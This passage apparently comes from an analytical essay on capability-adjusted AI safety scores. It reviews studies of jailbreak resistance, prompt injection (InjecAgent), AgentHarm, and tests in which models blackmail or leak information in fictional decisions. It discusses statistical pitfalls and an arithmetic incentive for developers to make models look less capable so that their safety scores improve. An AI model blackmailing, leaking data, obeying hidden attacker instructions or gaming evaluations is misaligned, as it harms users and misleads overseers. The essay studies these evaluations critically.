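The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance may have changed in the same direction. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. On the jailbreak test of Wang and colleagues, the correlation was +0.08 for the original models and +0.34 for the enlarged group of 41. The two studies used different tests, and the interval for the change from +0.08 to +0.34 also includes zero. But together with the reversal on TruthfulQA, these results make it risky to judge a new model by a line fitted to models from two years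 earlier.

### Related models

The reference models are also not independent. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano come from one developer and probably share much of their training, so their three points on a plot are not three separate pieces of evidence. Of the 22 models in the original group, six are from OpenAI, and Meta, Qwen and Mistral have three each.

Wang and colleagues measured how similar the models of one developer are. They took 33 models from the seven developers with at least three each and adjusted the safety scores for capability. The developer then accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 57% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the equivalent number of independent models as

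n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of models, m the typical group size and r the share of variation between groups. With n = 33 and m = 5.2, the 33 models are worth roughly 14 independent ones for the first test and 10 for the second.

The trend between capability and safety also differs by developer. The table gives the rank correlation for each developer with at least four models.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Models |
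|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |

Each developer has so few models that none of these figures is reliable by itself. But if the differences are real, the line across all models doesn't describe what happens when a single developer makes its models more capable. In image classification, by contrast, training a CIFAR-10 network longer or on more data usually moved it along the same line that separate models followed.

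Differences between developers are also the best evidence in the study that residuals reflect something lasting, because pure noise would not make models from the same developer resemble each other. Three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. The study can't establish the reason for these differences, which may be safety training or some ability that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

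### An incentive to look less capable

Where safety rises with capability, a lower capability score raises the residual, by an amount that depends on the slope of the line. With the invented lines from the first section, losing ten points of capability adds nine points to the truthfulness residual and five to the refusal residual. Where safety falls with capability, as sycophancy scores did in 2024, a higher capability score raises the residual, so a developer gains from leaked test questions or extra practice.

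This argument rests on arithmetic rather than a known case. Developers also have a strong incentive to seek high capability scores, because they advertise them, but they could advertise scores from a setting that uses a lot of compute and report the residual from one that uses little.

A model can also get a low capability score because its answers were missing or unusable. Wang and colleagues excluded Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models because they gave usable answers to fewer than half of the capability questions or reasoned without stopping. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have made these models look much less capable than they are, and their residuals would have been too high on any test where safety rises with capability. The obvious precaution is for one outside tester to run both tests on the same version of a model with the same settings, and to report how many answers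 were unusable.

The safety score needs similar checks, because adjusting for capability cannot fix a flawed metric. On R-Judge, o3-mini correctly clears 97% of the harmless records but misses many of the unsafe ones. Its score on the headline metric is 0.702, barely above the 0.690 that a model would get by calling every record unsafe.

### Three safety tests after adjustment

Wang and colleagues also tested whether adjusted safety scores predict a model's behaviour elsewhere, which any lasting property should do. Besides R-Judge and AgentHarm, they used InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. They compared each of these with three outside tests:

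- success at 40 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop
- avoiding blackmail and leaks in 100 fictional decisions
- refusing 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks.

The first row below gives the unadjusted correlation of each outside test with capability. The other rows give partial correlations controlling for the average of the standardised MMLU and GPQA scores, with 19 to 21 models in each cell.

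| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is clearly different from zero. If the models were independent, chance would produce a correlation this large about once in 2,000 tries. Resampling whole developers instead of single models gives a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97, so the correlation is probably positive but could be weak or almost perfect.

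Noise in the capability score can't explain this correlation. As in the ice cream example, noise leaves a false correlation only if capability influences both scores, and capability had almost no relation to jailbreak resistance in this group. For the same reason, the correlation would have been nearly the same without the adjustment.

Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports the idea that compliance is a fairly stable trait, in line with the refusal strictness that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. It doesn't support a general trait of safety, and AgentHarm scores barely predicted whether a model would blackmail someone or leak information.

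Across 17 models, AgentHarm's adjusted scores were unrelated to over-refusal on XSTest (−0.01). This is only weak evidence that AgentHarm doesn't simply reward models that refuse everything, because all but two of the models refused 15% or less of the harmless requests, and so there was little variation in over-refusal.

The tests in the other cells may still be related. With 18 models, a study has only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and the correlation would have to be 0.62 for that chance to reach 80%. The interval for AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so the true correlation could be strongly negative.

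Large correlations in small groups of models are equally uncertain. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 early on but +0.02 with 18 models. Even with 18, leaving out a single developer's models can move it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39. The correlation between MMLU and the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognised fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20.

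### Failed attempts that count as safe

AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, which may favour weak models. Among the 18 models that took all three agent tests, Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, with a GPQA accuracy of about 30%. Weak models don't always score well, though. Mistral-Nemo has an even lower GPQA accuracy and a safety score of only 0.35.

To check whether failed attempts produced the +0.72 correlation with jailbreak resistance, Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by another language model. The correlation fell only slightly, to +0.67. Missing results are a bigger concern, because two models had no valid AgentHarm run. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be +0.46, and the interval from resampling developers would include zero.

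Unusable output can distort InjecAgent scores just as badly. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output on only 116 of its 300 cases, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. More capable models gave valid output more often, so the choice of scoring rule also changes how strongly the safety score depends on capability.

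*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by counting irrelevant and incoherent answers separately from refusals. It has 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries, in a main language of that country. The paper tests ten leading models and 27 built for particular countries, three of which are shown here.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused |
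|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2-17B is safer than Sarvam-105B if judged only by attack success, but it hardly ever refuses. Attack success and irrelevant answers correlated at −0.81 across the 27 models. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an answer can't count as both.

The ten leading models almost never gave irrelevant answers, so the problem mainly affects the weak end of a trend line. Weak models that look safe because they can't follow the prompt raise that end and flatten the line. The line then underpredicts the safety of the strongest models, which makes their residuals too high. It is better to count the weak models' incoherent answers separately than to leave those models out, because without them it is hard to tell whether there is a trend.

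### From one unfamiliar test to another

If a residual reflects a general property, a model that does better than expected on one unfamiliar dataset should also do so on others. Taori and colleagues found only weak agreement of this kind among image classifiers. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same agreement in language models.

In their task, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on one of two large collections of such sentence pairs. They tested each model at many points during training, both on held-out pairs from the same collection (in-distribution, or ID) and on seven other datasets (out-of-distribution, or OOD). For each of those seven datasets, they fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy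 from ID accuracy and computed the residuals. They then correlated the residuals for every pair of datasets.

The correlations had no consistent sign. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Neither larger models nor a particular training collection produced more consistent results, and replacing the curves with straight lines made little difference.

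The raw accuracies looked more orderly. After training on 128 examples from either collection, the best score on each OOD dataset came from the largest OPT model or the largest OLMo2 model. Model size and ID accuracy could explain this, so Boglioni and colleagues controlled for both.

Noise in ID accuracy is unlikely to have caused the negative correlations, because it makes residuals correlate positively when accuracy on both OOD datasets rises with true ID performance. Chance is a better explanation for some of them, since several models were barely better than guessing on some datasets. For example, the largest OPT model had 96.1% ID accuracy after training on one collection and 86.0% after training on the other, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. When a model can't do a dataset at all, its residuals on that dataset contain little except noise, so their correlations could easily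 have either sign.

All the residuals in one correlation also come from training runs of the same model, so the experiment shows whether they rise and fall together during training rather than comparing finished models. One developer's models could still differ from another's in a lasting way. Boglioni and colleagues studied only one task and no model above 32 billion parameters, but their result is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a positive residual on one truthfulness test would have one on another.

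### One model in ten languages

Testing the same model in several languages is another way to control for capability. Choi and colleagues gave the ten leading models 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, in each of the study's ten languages. They compared the results with two safety measures, attack success rate and cultural sensitivity. Cultural sensitivity is the share of relevant answers in which a model detects a local taboo in an otherwise ordinary request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye.

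Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher MMLU accuracy correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47) and more cultural sensitivity (+0.84). When Choi and colleagues removed each model's average over the languages and each language's average over the models, the correlations weakened to −0.03 and +0.23.

In an invented example, model A scores 90% on MMLU in English and 86% in Korean, and attacks succeed 10% of the time in both languages. Model B scores 80% and 76%, and attacks succeed 50% of the time in both. Across the four model-language pairs, higher MMLU accuracy goes with fewer successful attacks. But neither model is easier to attack in its weaker language, so the correlation disappears once we subtract each model's average.

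Most of the original correlation with attack success therefore comes from fixed differences between models or between languages. The 100 combinations contain only ten models, and a correlation of −0.47 across ten independent points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to +0.23. Capability may explain the differences between models, but so could safety training, equally well, since the developers of strong models may do more of it.

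The language averages can also be misleading. Korean has the lowest average MMLU accuracy of the ten languages, 84.4%, but the second-highest cultural sensitivity, 59.8%. Since the test pairs each language with one country, it can't separate the effect of knowing Korean from that of knowing Korea.

Capability may still affect attack success despite the drop to −0.03. Average MMLU accuracy differs by less than five points between the best and worst languages, so measurement noise makes up a larger share of the variation left after the averages are removed, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The remaining +0.23 for cultural sensitivity may be too low for the same reason.

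Comparing a model with itself across languages needs no trend line across developers, and it controls for everything about the model that stays the same in all languages. But the model's general level of safety also stays the same, so the comparison removes what a capability-adjusted safety score is supposed to measure. It can show whether a model is less safe in languages where it is less capable, but not whether it is safer than another model of equal capability.

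The raw results are informative for that comparison because the gaps are so large. Claude-4.5-Sonnet let through 0.4% to 9.1% of attacks, depending on the country, and Mistral-Large-3 let through 96.7% to 100%. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast with other jailbreaks and partly different models. Anthropic's best models resisted nearly all of those jailbreaks, while Mistral-Large resisted only 9%.

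The two studies' results differ for OpenAI. Its best models were also close to perfect in the first study, but 47.1% of the attacks in *XL-SafetyBench* succeeded against GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano or Gemini-2.5-Flash, and such attacks may work better on later models from the same developers. A large residual calculated from these scores could therefore depend on which models the testers used to select the attacks.
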